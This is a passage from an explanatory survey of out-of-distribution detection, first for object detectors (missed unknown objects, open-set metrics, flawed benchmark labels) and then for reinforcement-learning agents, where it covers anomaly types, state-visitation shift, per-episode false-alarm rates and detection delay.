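An image classifier labels every picture, so every picture can be given an out-of-distribution score. An object detector must find the objects in a picture before it labels them. Suppose a detector trained on the ten animals receives a photograph of a horse, an okapi and a wheelbarrow. It may draw a box around the okapi and label it a horse, and draw no box around the wheelbarrow. The scores from earlier sections might flag the mislabelled okapi, but they can't flag the wheelbarrow, because they are computed only for objects that have a box.

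### How a detector finds and names objects

Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, works in two stages. First, a small network called the region proposal network gives each box in a dense set of candidates an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. The highest-scoring candidates go to a second stage, which adjusts their edges and assigns each a probability for every known class and one for "background". YOLO, a family of faster detectors, predicts boxes and classes in one pass. Detectors descended from DETR, a transformer, start from a fixed set of learned queries, each of which produces one box with class scores.

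Detectors usually produce about 1,000 boxes per image, far more than there are objects. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) describe how detectors filter them in *FindMeIfYouCan*. The detector discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, usually the one that gives the best accuracy on the known classes. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 then remove duplicates by keeping only the most confident box when several overlap heavily. The detector treats the rest of the image as background.

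The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If one 10 × 10 box is shifted 2 pixels horizontally from another, they share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.67. Many tests count an object as found if a predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object's true box. Accuracy on known classes is usually reported as mean average precision (mAP), the area under each class's precision-recall curve, averaged over the classes.

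### How an unknown object disappears

Objects from unseen classes "may be misclassified or entirely ignored" (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*). Earlier sections covered misclassification. Ignoring an object has no equivalent in ordinary image classification, and the way detectors learn makes it more likely.

During training, candidate boxes that don't match any box labelled by people get the target "background". Suppose a training photograph of horses also shows a wheelbarrow, which nobody labelled because it isn't one of the ten animals. A candidate box that fits the wheelbarrow perfectly then counts as background, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the detector gives to background. Raising p from 20% to 95% reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.05. The region proposal network also learns to give the wheelbarrow a low objectness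 score. Training therefore penalises the detector for detecting an object that its user might later want to know about.

This penalty doesn't apply to an okapi that never appears in the training photographs. The detector may still ignore the okapi, or it may draw a box around the animal because it looks like a horse. Which error occurs therefore depends partly on what else was in the training images.

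Unlabelled objects are common in detection datasets. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, searched two standard test sets with a pretrained detector. They found at least one object from outside the labelled classes in 16.5% of the images in BDD100K, a driving dataset, and in 8.7% of those in PASCAL VOC, which has 20 everyday classes. The true shares may be higher, since an automatic search misses some objects. The training images probably contain unlabelled objects too.

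### Three tasks

Researchers have responded with three different tasks:

| Task | Okapi boxed as "horse" | Wheelbarrow with no box | Someone later labels okapis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD object detection | Flag the box | Outside the task | Outside the task |
| Open-set detection | Report it as "unknown" | Find it and report it as "unknown" | Outside the task |
| Open-world detection | Report it as "unknown" | Find it and report it as "unknown" | Learn "okapi" without forgetting the ten animals |

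OOD object detection is the closest to OOD detection in image classification, because it applies an OOD score to each box. Open-set detection is harder because the system must distinguish unknown objects from background as well as from known objects. Montoya and colleagues credit Dhamija and colleagues with formalising open-set detection in 2020, and say that researchers on the two tasks have since worked separately, with different methods, tests and measures.

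*Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) traces the term "open-world object detection" to a 2021 paper by Joseph and colleagues, and uses it to mean perceiving every object in a scene, whether or not its class appeared in training. Other authors reserve the term for systems that also learn new classes over time, as in the table.

### Ten unknown objects, two detectors

To evaluate OOD object detection, researchers usually compute AUROC and FPR@95 over predicted boxes, in the same way as over whole images in classification. They run the detector on ID images and treat every predicted box as ID, then run it on images that should contain no known objects and treat every predicted box as OOD.

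Suppose the test images contain ten unknown objects. Detector A draws boxes around two of them and flags both as unknown. Detector B draws boxes around eight, flags six as unknown, and labels the other two as known classes. Both use a threshold that accepts 95% of ID boxes, and neither draws any other boxes on these images.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects flagged | 2 | 6 |
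| Unknown objects given a known name | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown objects with no box | 8 | 2 |
| FPR@95 over boxes | 0% | 25% |
| Unknown recall | 2/10 | 6/10 |
| Absolute open-set error | 0 | 2 |

A does better on the box-level measure. Its AUROC is at least 95%, while B's could be as low as 71%. But A never reports eight of the ten objects, and these misses do not affect either score.

Unknown recall is the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector boxes accurately enough and marks as unknown. It favours B because an ignored object counts as a miss. Absolute open-set error counts the times the detector assigns an unknown object to a known class. This measure favours A, and a detector that ignored every unknown object would score zero, the best possible result. Montoya and colleagues divide this error by the number of labelled unknown objects, which makes datasets of different sizes easier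 to compare.

Wilderness impact measures how much unknown objects reduce precision on the known classes:

WI = FPᵤ / (TPₖ + FPₖ),

where TPₖ is the number of correct known-class boxes, FPₖ is the number of wrong ones that unknown objects did not cause, and FPᵤ is the number that they did. Researchers often calculate it at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of known objects. If B also draws 80 correct and 20 incorrect boxes on known objects, its wilderness impact is 2/100 = 0.02, and its precision drops from 80% to 78.4%. Like absolute open-set error, it doesn't penalise ignored objects.

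Unknown recall is also easy to inflate. A third detector could draw 1,000 boxes, mark them all as unknown and find all ten unknown objects, but only 1% of its boxes would be correct. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) therefore limits detectors to 100 boxes per image when measuring unknown recall. Another safeguard is to report unknown precision, the share of boxes marked as unknown that contain an unknown object.

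B is usually the better choice for a vehicle that must avoid obstacles, because it detects an object in eight cases out of ten, even though it mislabels two of them. A might be better for counting animals, where falsely detecting a horse makes the count wrong but ignoring a wheelbarrow does no harm.

### Judging the boxes that exist

The earliest methods looked for signs that a box had the wrong class label. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) adapted a technique from image classification. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and users normally disable it afterwards. Miller and colleagues left it on, so each pass over an image used a slightly different network.

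In one example, a single ordinary pass produced 9 boxes, and 42 passes with dropout produced 393. The method groups boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.95 with each other, which gave 29 groups. It averages the class probabilities in each group to get q, calculates the entropy −Σ qₖ log qₖ, and rejects the group if the entropy is above a threshold.

As with the ensembles described earlier, the average has high entropy when confident predictions disagree, so the method can reject an okapi that half the passes classify as a horse and half as a cow.

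Grouping the boxes is a step that classification doesn't need. When Miller and colleagues lowered the required IoU to 0.8, the method often merged boxes around different objects in cluttered scenes. At 0.95, boxes around one object can end up in several groups. *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (2018) points out that earlier studies had not examined how their choice of grouping method affected results.

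The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. On 30,000 computer-generated indoor images, the ordinary SSD detector made 18,331 open-set errors at an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.220. With ten dropout passes, it could reach the same F1 score with 8,225 errors. But with 42 passes, it made 32,034 errors at the threshold that gave its best F1 score, 0.309. With more passes, the detector found more known objects but also gave known labels to more unknown ones. Each pass took 0.05 seconds, so 42 passes took about two seconds per image.

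Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), from 2022, changes how Faster R-CNN trains. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class, samples feature vectors from it and keeps very unlikely ones as artificial outliers. Training then separates the energy scores of these outliers from those of real known objects. At test time, the detector uses each box's energy score to determine whether to flag it as unknown.

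SAFE (2023), short for sensitivity-aware features, adds a filter to a trained detector. For each box, it collects features from layers that respond strongly to unusual inputs. A small network learns to tell ordinary training images from copies with small adversarial changes, using these features. The copies stand in for unknown objects. A newer filter, from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting*, uses a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion to check a box against its predicted class. If the detector calls an okapi a horse, the image model may produce something that doesn't match the actual picture.

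Post-hoc scores from image classification also work on boxes if the detector has features or logits for each one. Montoya and colleagues could test feature scores on Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a transformer detector, but not on YOLOv8, which has no final features that clearly belong to a single box. The table shows box-level AUROCs in percent for Faster R-CNN, with OOD images from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The first two columns use VOC as the ID data, and the last uses BDD100K.

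| Score | VOC, near | VOC, far | BDD100K, "farther" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.8 | 77.3 | 80.0 |
| Energy | 86.5 | 82.3 | 72.4 |
| GEN | 87.4 | 84.5 | 78.8 |
| ASH | 82.9 | 74.5 | 48.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.8 | 64.9 | 89.5 |
| ViM | 75.7 | 77.8 | 91.4 |
| LaRD | 73.8 | 68.6 | 96.6 |
| VOS training with energy | 90.0 | 89.1 | 84.8 |

LaRD scores a box using features from an intermediate layer, and the results shown for it are from the best of three versions. VOS training improves the energy score's results in every column and leaves mAP almost unchanged. No score does best everywhere. ASH is a reasonable choice for the VOC detector but no better than guessing for the BDD100K one, and the opposite is true of Mahalanobis distance.

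None of these filters can flag an object that the detector missed. Dropout sampling partly avoids this problem because extra passes can draw boxes around objects that a single pass misses, but it was designed to reject doubtful boxes.

### Finding objects that nobody labelled

ORE, the 2021 system by Joseph and colleagues, changes what Faster R-CNN learns about unlabelled objects. During training, it finds candidate boxes that have high objectness scores but match no label, and labels the highest-scoring ones "unknown" instead of "background". This is pseudo-labelling, since the detector supplies the labels rather than a person. ORE also trains features from the same class to stay close together, and uses energy to separate known objects from unknown ones. When people later label a new class, ORE trains on it and then revisits a small stored set of older examples to limit forgetting.

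Pseudo-labelling addresses the cause of ignored objects, but it relies on objectness scores from a network trained on the labelled classes. An object unlike any of those classes may never score high enough to be labelled "unknown", and a fence or a patch of shadow might get that label instead.

Later systems choose or use the unlabelled boxes differently. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, summarise four that build on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector:

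- OW-DETR uses the network's attention to choose boxes for pseudo-labelling.
- CAT finds objects and identifies them in successive steps, and adjusts its pseudo-labels during training.
- PROB fits one Gaussian distribution to objects of all classes together and derives objectness from it.
- Hyp-OW places boxes in a curved space that suits hierarchies of classes, and uses their distance from the known classes to choose pseudo-labels.

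Zhang, Lu and Betz suspected that an ordinary detector already computes useful signs of objectness, because it has learned so many kinds of object. Their method, NAN-SPOT, looks for these signs in the negative-aware norm (NAN), which other researchers had developed for image classification. For a feature vector z,

NAN(z) = Σ |zᵢ| / (number of i with zᵢ > 0).

For the vector (4, 0, 2, 0), the sum is 6 and two values are positive, so the norm is 3. For (2, 1, 2, 1), the sum is also 6, but four values are positive, so the norm is 1.5. A high norm means the response is strong relative to the number of active features.

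In image classification, a high norm suggests a known class. In object detection, Zhang, Lu and Betz found that the norm also tended to be higher for unknown objects than for background, though it is a noisy sign. In one picture, the ten boxes with the highest norms included both zebras, as well as tiny regions and boxes along the edges.

NAN-SPOT therefore combines the norm with other information:

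1. A pretrained Deformable DETR produces boxes and class probabilities.
2. For each box, NAN-SPOT records the norm, the highest class probability, the size of the box, and how close its centre and its edges are to the border of the image.
3. A random forest (a set of decision trees) or a small neural network turns these values into an objectness score.
4. A box with high class confidence keeps its known name. A box with low confidence but high objectness becomes "unknown", and the rest become background.

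The last step uses a confidence threshold of 0.25, which gave the best balance between known-class accuracy and unknown recall on a separate set of images.

The results below are for COCO-Open, a test set that Zhang, Lu and Betz built, in which the 80 COCO classes are known and all other objects are unknown. Recall is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than using 0.5 alone.

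| Method | mAP on known classes | Unknown recall | Open-set errors | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 45.7% | 13.5% | 3,755 | 323 |
| CAT | 49.9% | 9.6% | 4,131 | 476 |
| PROB | 48.4% | 37.6% | 1,855 | 140 |
| Hyp-OW | 48.6% | 37.5% | 881 | 142 |
| NAN-SPOT (random forest) | 49.3% | 39.2% | 308 | 0.02 |

NAN-SPOT has the highest unknown recall and the fewest open-set errors, but the comparison isn't entirely even. Its objectness module trains on about 400 of the 504 images in the COCO-OOD dataset, where people have labelled the unknown objects. Pseudo-labelling is meant to avoid the need for such labels. NAN-SPOT's training time of 0.02 hours, about a minute, also excludes the training of the Deformable DETR it starts from.

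The norm adds little. Without it, unknown recall is 37.4%, practically the same as PROB's. Removing class confidence instead lowers recall to 34.7%. The more useful result is probably that an ordinary detector already draws boxes around many unknown objects, and that a small amount of labelled data is enough to find them among its low-confidence boxes. The method still misses more than 60% of unknown objects by this measure.

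### When the labels are incomplete

Measures such as unknown recall require labels for the unknown objects. If a detector correctly marks an unlabelled traffic cone as unknown, the detection counts as a false alarm, while ignoring the cone doesn't affect the score.

Zhang, Lu and Betz found many such gaps in COCO-Mixed, an earlier test set for open-set detection. They removed ambiguous images, such as one of a soup whose vegetables might or might not count as separate objects, and relabelled the rest by hand. A second person checked every label. The number of images fell from 897 to 890, while the number of labelled unknown objects rose from 433 to 1,853.

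The new labels changed the results considerably:

| Method | Unknown recall, COCO-Mixed | Unknown recall, COCO-Open | Open-set errors, COCO-Mixed | Open-set errors, COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 15.9% | 9.6% | 1,343 | 4,131 |
| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% | 770 | 1,855 |
| Hyp-OW | 48.7% | 37.5% | 326 | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT (random forest) | 48.1% | 39.2% | 104 | 308 |

Recall fell for all four methods, presumably because the first annotators had labelled the more noticeable objects. The ranking also changed. Hyp-OW had slightly higher recall than NAN-SPOT on COCO-Mixed but lower recall on COCO-Open. A lead of one or two points on an incompletely labelled test set is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

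CAT makes 4,131 open-set errors on COCO-Open, which has only 1,853 labelled unknown objects, so the count must include several boxes around the same object. A detector can therefore lower its open-set error count by drawing fewer duplicate boxes, without recognising any more unknown objects.

Labels are a bigger problem in LVIS, which adds hundreds of rarer classes to COCO images but leaves many instances unlabelled. NAN-SPOT's unknown recall on LVIS is only 18.1%, and Zhang, Lu and Betz attribute the low scores there to the annotations rather than harder images.

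### Known objects in the OOD images

Tests of OOD object detection assume that the OOD images contain no known objects, so every box the detector predicts on them is wrong and the unknown objects don't need labels. Most of this research has used one benchmark, introduced with VOS, with VOC and BDD100K as ID data and images from COCO and Open Images as OOD data.

The assumption fails here much as it did for the classification benchmarks. Montoya and colleagues found people or parts of people in 106 of the OOD images and dining tables in 142, although both are VOC classes. The tables had been missed because the labels covered only the objects on them, such as spoons and pizza.

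Wu and colleagues measured the effect on YOLO models. They searched the 1,852 Open Images pictures with a detector that recognises more than 500 categories, and found at least one known object in 104 of them (5.6%). But the 220 known objects in those images amounted to about 13% of all the boxes the tested models drew, because detectors are good at finding objects they know. Removing these images lowered the FPR@95 by 9.9 percentage points with VOC as the ID data and by 5.6 with BDD100K. Earlier methods were therefore somewhat better at flagging wrong boxes than their published scores suggest.

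Unknown objects in the ID images cause a different error. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes on ID images, and 30 of the boxes contain unlabelled camels and penguins. Under the 95% rule, the filter can flag 50 boxes. If it flags all 30 unknown animals, it can flag only 20 of the 970 known objects, or 2.1% instead of the intended 5%. The tester therefore has to loosen the threshold, so the filter misses more unknown objects in the OOD images.

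Wu and colleagues also removed unusual known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, because these raise the threshold in the same way. The FPR@95 of the nearest-neighbour score then fell from 53.8% to 44.7% on VOC. This correction is less convincing, because a user would want the detector to accept a strange-looking bird. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without such objects.

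### Images without any boxes

Contamination made the detectors look worse than they are, but leaving out images where they drew no boxes made them look better. Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no boxes on 59% of the Open Images pictures and 45% of the COCO pictures. Published AUROCs for that detector on Open Images therefore covered only about 40% of the images. VOS training reduced the share of Open Images pictures without boxes only from 59% to 54%.

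In the remaining images, a box may not contain the unknown object either. In one example, the detector misses the camels and reports a car where there is none. A filter that flags the false car gets full credit, even though the camels remain undetected. Wu and colleagues found similar errors in YOLO, which often reported birds in pictures with green, tree-filled backgrounds. The detector's internal activity concentrated on the vegetation, probably because birds in the training photographs often appeared among trees.

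Montoya and colleagues built a replacement benchmark with 7,767 images. They removed known objects by hand and used the labelled boxes to measure recall of unknown objects. For VOC, near objects resemble one of the 20 classes, such as zebras ("horse"), laptops ("television") and beds ("couch"), and far objects resemble none of them. They call the images for BDD100K "farther" because everyday scenes look even less like that dataset's street scenes.

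The detectors found about 14% of the unknown objects in the near sets, averaged over methods and architectures. In the farther sets, they found about 3% with scores that use logits and about 9% with scores that use only features. The AUROCs in the earlier table are much higher. LaRD reached 96.6% on the farther COCO images because it was very good at recognising the wrong boxes, but the detectors drew no box around most of the unknown objects.

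Near objects, which resemble the training classes, were easier to find than far ones, the reverse of the usual result in image classification. A zebra looks enough like a horse for the detector to draw a box around it, and a filter can then flag it as unknown, although the detector is also more likely to accept it as a horse. Montoya and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because detectors have to locate objects. The comparison between the near and far sets is better evidence for this than the comparison with the farther sets, which also involves a change of detector and training data.

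The recall figures depend on the confidence threshold for drawing boxes. Montoya and colleagues set it for the best accuracy on known classes, and acknowledge that a lower threshold would pass more unknown objects to the filters. It would also pass more boxes that contain no object.

### Teaching a detector to ignore unknowns

Wu and colleagues propose preventing wrong boxes instead of flagging them. They fine-tune a detector on its original training data plus about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them. They train the detector to classify every box on these extra images as background.

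A YOLOv10 model trained on BDD100K drew 1,367 boxes on 2,000 OOD images. Fine-tuning reduced this to 218, and adding a nearest-neighbour filter reduced it to 127, a total reduction of 91%. Accuracy on known classes fell by about one percentage point. The method also worked on Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, with somewhat smaller reductions in most cases.

This is useful when false reports cause the harm. But it deliberately trains the detector to ignore unknown objects, which leaving wheelbarrows unlabelled does by accident. In the example with ten unknown objects, it would make detector B more like detector A, and a detector that ignored all ten would get a perfect score because it drew no boxes. The 91% reduction therefore doesn't show that the detector has become better at finding unknown objects, and it may have become worse.

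In one of their tests, driving detectors often labelled horses as pedestrians, and fine-tuning on 100 horse images cut these errors from more than 1,000 to about 300. This is a clear improvement for counting pedestrians, but not necessarily for driving. A car would still have reason to avoid a horse labelled as a pedestrian, but it might not avoid one treated as background unless another sensor detects it.

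### Detectors that take a list of names

Open-vocabulary detectors such as OWLv2 and YOLOE accept class names as text, much as CLIP does for whole images. A user can add "okapi" to the list of classes without labelling any okapis or retraining the detector. These detectors can also help clean test sets. Wu and colleagues gave YOLOE the names of the known classes and discarded any candidate OOD image in which it found one of them.

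For such a detector, an unknown object is again one that the user hasn't listed. The user can add extra names, like the negative labels used in classification, but still has to think of "wheelbarrow" or a general word that covers it. Otherwise the detector may give the wheelbarrow the closest name on the list or draw no box around it at all. A related difficulty is that most earlier work with vision-language models assumed one dominant object per image, which suits a photograph of an okapi better than one of a busy street. *UNI-OOD*, which uses these models for both boxes and whole images, addresses this difficulty.

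A detector can also draw a wrong box for a name on its list. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested OWLv2 and YOLOE on photographs of objects before and after an essential part was edited out. When the threshold was low enough for OWLv2 to be right on 80.5% of the originals, it was right on only 41.5% of the edited photographs and reported the removed part in the rest. At its default threshold, it was right on 83.8% of the edited photographs but only 47.4% of the originals. The dataset is small, so the percentages are uncertain, but the errors suggest that OWLv2 relies partly on where a part ought to be. A detector that does this could also give an unknown object the name of whatever usually appears in its place.

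## Why do these methods transfer poorly to sequential decisions?

The image classifiers and object detectors in the earlier sections receive a picture, give an answer and stop. A warehouse robot's decisions move the robot, which affects what its camera records next. Researchers call such a system an agent. At each step, the agent is in a state s, which might include its position, its speed and the locations of the shelves. It receives an observation of that state, such as a camera image, and chooses an action a, such as driving forward. The transition dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each possible next state s′. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a | s). In reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. One run from start to finish is an episode.

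Image methods rely on assumptions that suit a collection of photographs but often fail for an agent, even though an image detector can be run on every frame from a robot's camera.

### Actions are not labels

In image classification, class labels distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift, but a reinforcement-learning agent has no set of labels. Its actions are the closest substitute. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fits one Gaussian distribution per action, where an image method would fit one per class, and flags observations from Atari games by their Mahalanobis distance from these distributions.

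Unlike a class label, an action doesn't describe what an image shows. A robot may brake for a person, a wall or a closed door, and braking may also be the best response to an object it has never encountered. One of the robot's existing actions is often a good choice in an unfamiliar state, whereas a classifier trained on ten other animals has no correct label for an okapi.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) classifies anomalies by whether they change observations or dynamics, in place of the missing labels. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudge on a robot's lens, changes the agent's observations but not the transition dynamics. A semantic anomaly, such as a slippery floor, changes the dynamics. Both can happen at once. In the paper's example, a hailstorm disturbs a self-driving car's camera images and makes the road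 slippery. The paper calls detecting either kind generalized OOD detection.

These terms match their image counterparts only loosely. Fog in a photo of a horse doesn't change the label, but a sensory anomaly can change which action is best. If a faulty sensor reports the robot one metre to the left of its true position, the action that used to suit that reading may drive it into a shelf. The usual reason for not flagging covariate shift, that the correct label stays the same, therefore doesn't apply. Conversely, a slightly slippery floor may leave every best action unchanged.

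The observations may not show which kind of anomaly has occurred. If the robot's position readings start to advance by two metres per step instead of one, its wheels may be turning faster or its sensor may have changed scale. Papers also use the terms differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines sensory shift by a change in transition probabilities, which Nasvytis and colleagues would normally call semantic.

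### Novelty as a lasting change

Other researchers use "novelty" to mean a change in the world rather than an unusual input. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a sudden change to the mechanics or properties of the environment, including the agent's own sensors. The number of actions, the format of the observations and the agent's goal stay the same. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) adds that the change is permanent, so a scratched camera lens is a novelty but a single corrupted frame is not.

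*Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in terms of contexts, each of which determines the possible states and the transition dynamics. The agent cannot observe the context directly, so a detector has to infer whether the current one is familiar. The context may also change partway through an episode.

NovGrid tests agents on such changes in a small grid world. In one test, the agent must fetch a yellow key to open a door and reach its goal. After the change, only a blue key opens the door. The grid still looks the same, so the first evidence of the change comes when the yellow key fails. If the agent takes 20 steps after the change to fetch the yellow key and reach the door, no detector can detect the change during those steps.

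An agent may never encounter evidence of some changes. In another NovGrid test, lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to cross. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that the agent has to experience this change to become aware of it. But an agent that has learned to avoid lava may never step on it. Balloch and colleagues call a change a shortcut novelty if it makes a shorter solution possible, a barrier novelty if it makes the best solution longer, and a delta novelty if it leaves the best solution's length unchanged.

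Shortcuts are probably the hardest of the three to detect because the old policy often still works. For example, an agent may keep fetching a key for a door that is no longer locked. The detector in an image test is given the picture of the okapi, but an agent's detector receives evidence of a change only if the agent's actions reveal it.

### The agent helps produce its own inputs

Tests of image detectors usually treat the pictures as independent draws from a fixed distribution. An agent's states follow a different rule. If dₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, then

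dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ dₜ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

How often an agent encounters each state depends on where it starts, its policy and the transition dynamics. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) stress that the policy helps generate its own future inputs. A new policy can lead to unfamiliar states even if the environment has not changed.

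Suppose the warehouse robot spends 1% of its training steps in the right-hand aisle, and a detector flags the rarest 5% of training states, including all those in that aisle. If an updated policy then sends the robot there for half of its steps, the detector will flag at least half of all steps, although the warehouse and the robot's wheels work as before.

Whether these alarms are false depends on what the user wants to know. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. In state-based OOD execution, the agent reaches a state that it encountered too rarely in training. In environment-based OOD execution, the transition dynamics differ from those in training. The alarms in the right-hand aisle are reasonable warnings that the robot lacks experience there, but they would mislead a user who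 took them as evidence that the warehouse had changed.

Prashant and colleagues also count a state as OOD if its outcomes are highly random, however often the agent has visited it. This is broader than the term's usual meaning, because more experience would not make such a state less OOD. They include these states because the agent's choice of action has little effect on what happens in them.

The agent's actions can also turn one change into many unfamiliar observations. Müller and colleagues give the example of an agent that drives over a shelf because somebody has moved it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. A hundred frames of the fallen products all result from the moved shelf, so they are not independent evidence. A detector could flag every frame and still miss the moved shelf, which is the only change the agent did not cause.

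Even normal inputs change during an episode. A simulated spacecraft starts high above the ground and finishes close to it, so a detector's scores may rise or fall when nothing is wrong. With one threshold for the whole episode, the false-alarm rate then varies between phases. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) found in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that this drift alone made eight of fifteen detectors appear to detect a change in episodes that had none.

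### A change that no single frame reveals

In a world with three states that repeat in the order A, B, C, the order might change to A, C, B. Each state still makes up a third of all steps, so individual frames have exactly the same distribution before and after the change.

No score computed from a single frame can detect this change, even with a larger network or better features. Suppose a detector gives each of the three states a different score. Pairing a frame from before the change with one from after it gives nine equally likely combinations of states. The later frame has the higher score in three, the lower score in three and the same score in three. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (3 + 1.5)/9 = 0.5.

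A model of the transitions detects the change immediately. In training, B always follows A, so P(B | A) = 1 and P(C | A) = 0. After the change, A leads to C, a transition to which the model assigns probability 0. It also assigns probability 0 to the new transitions from B and C, so it detects the change at the first step, whichever state the system is in when the change occurs.

When an agent chooses actions, a detector that uses only pairs of successive states can miss a fault. Suppose "forward" moves the agent from A to B, B to C and C to A, while "back" moves it the other way. In training, the agent uses both actions equally often in every state. A fault then swaps their effects. Every pair of successive states remains as common as before, so a detector that ignores actions again has an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that includes actions could detect the fault, because "forward" never led from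 A to C in training.

Some image methods can detect this fault if they score the whole combination (s, a, s′). A nearest-neighbour detector that stores these combinations finds no match for (A, "forward", C). A Mahalanobis detector still fails if each state and action has its own 0-or-1 variable. It uses only averages and covariances, which describe at most two variables at a time, and the swap doesn't change how often any pair of values occurs.

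Some changes take even longer sequences to show up. Nasvytis and colleagues test sensor noise of the form

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₂ + εₜ,

where εₜ is fresh random noise and φ sets how strongly each value depends on the one two steps earlier. Before the change, the values are independent. Afterwards, they have the same overall size, and neighbouring values are still independent of each other. If the observation consists of this noise alone, as in their simplest test, a detector needs at least three successive observations to find the pattern. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that real faults often persist over time in some way. For example, dust on a lens causes a run of systematic errors, not random misreadings.

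A detector that looks only at transitions has the opposite weakness. If somebody carries the robot to another building with the same kind of floor, a good transition model may still predict every movement correctly and raise no alarm. A detector that scores single frames could flag the unfamiliar rooms.

### Five hundred tests in one episode

OOD detectors for images are often evaluated at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ID images. If a detector with the same false-alarm rate runs at every step of an agent's episode, a normal episode of 500 steps will produce an average of 500 × 0.05 = 25 false alarms. If the steps were independent, the chance of finishing the episode without a false alarm would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion.

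In image classification, a false alarm usually affects one image. For an agent, it can end the whole run, as in the procedures of Nasvytis et al. and Prashant et al. If the run continues, frequent false alarms can still tire the people who must respond to them and make the agent switch policies too often, as Müller et al. warn.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in the episode at 5%, the rate p at each independent step must satisfy

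1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.01%, or about one false alarm in 9,700 steps.

Successive scores are usually correlated, however, which makes false alarms cluster. At a 5% rate per step, a normal 500-step episode still averages 25 false alarms. In the extreme case where the score never changes within an episode, 5% of normal episodes have 500 false alarms and the rest have none, so the rate per episode is also 5%. If the score instead stays the same for blocks of ten steps, an episode contains 50 independent tests. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and reducing it to 5% requires a rate of about 0.1% per step.

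The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, however the scores are correlated. A rate of 0.01% per step therefore keeps it to at most 500 × 0.01% = 5%. If the scores are strongly correlated, this rate is stricter than necessary.

A more direct approach is to set the threshold using whole episodes. Nasvytis and colleagues do this for one of their detectors by recording its highest score in each normal episode. To allow false alarms in 1% of episodes, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these maxima. This accounts for correlation without modeling it, but it requires many normal episodes. With only 100, the threshold depends on the one or two most unusual episodes. The method also assumes that later episodes are about as long as those used to set the threshold, because a longer episode has more chances to exceed it.

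A stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose higher scores mean more unusual inputs, normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution, and a change shifts that distribution up by two standard deviations. The detector then has an AUROC of 92%. It flags 64% of the steps after the change if the false-alarm rate is 5% per step, but only about 4% if the rate is 0.01%. If the steps are independent, the average wait for the first correct alarm rises from fewer than 2 steps to about 23. Combining scores over several steps can recover much of this loss when the change lasts.

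### The cost of a late alarm

An agent's mistake changes the state in which it makes its next decision, so errors can grow, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. Suppose an unexpected wind accelerates a drone sideways by 0.1 metres per second squared and its policy doesn't correct for this. The drone is 5 metres off course after 10 seconds and 20 metres after 20 seconds, so doubling the detection delay quadruples the error. A policy that does correct for the wind keeps the drone safer but makes the change harder to detect from the drone's position alone.

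Some errors are irreversible. The robot can't undo the damage from driving over the shelf, and a crashed spacecraft can't attempt the landing again. A detector that scores transitions always lags, because it can't compare the outcome with its prediction until it receives the next state. If a floor tile in a grid world became deadly without looking different, the first unusual transition would be the one that ended the episode. A single-frame detector can raise an alarm before the agent acts, but only if the danger is visible.

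A fall in the agent's reward is usually an even later signal. Rewards can be many steps apart, and even frequent rewards may have to fall for some time before the decline is clear. Zollicoffer and colleagues warn that when the stakes are high, this may be too late for the agent to recover. Müller and colleagues add that it may be impossible to calculate the reward after deployment, for example if it depends on human judgement.

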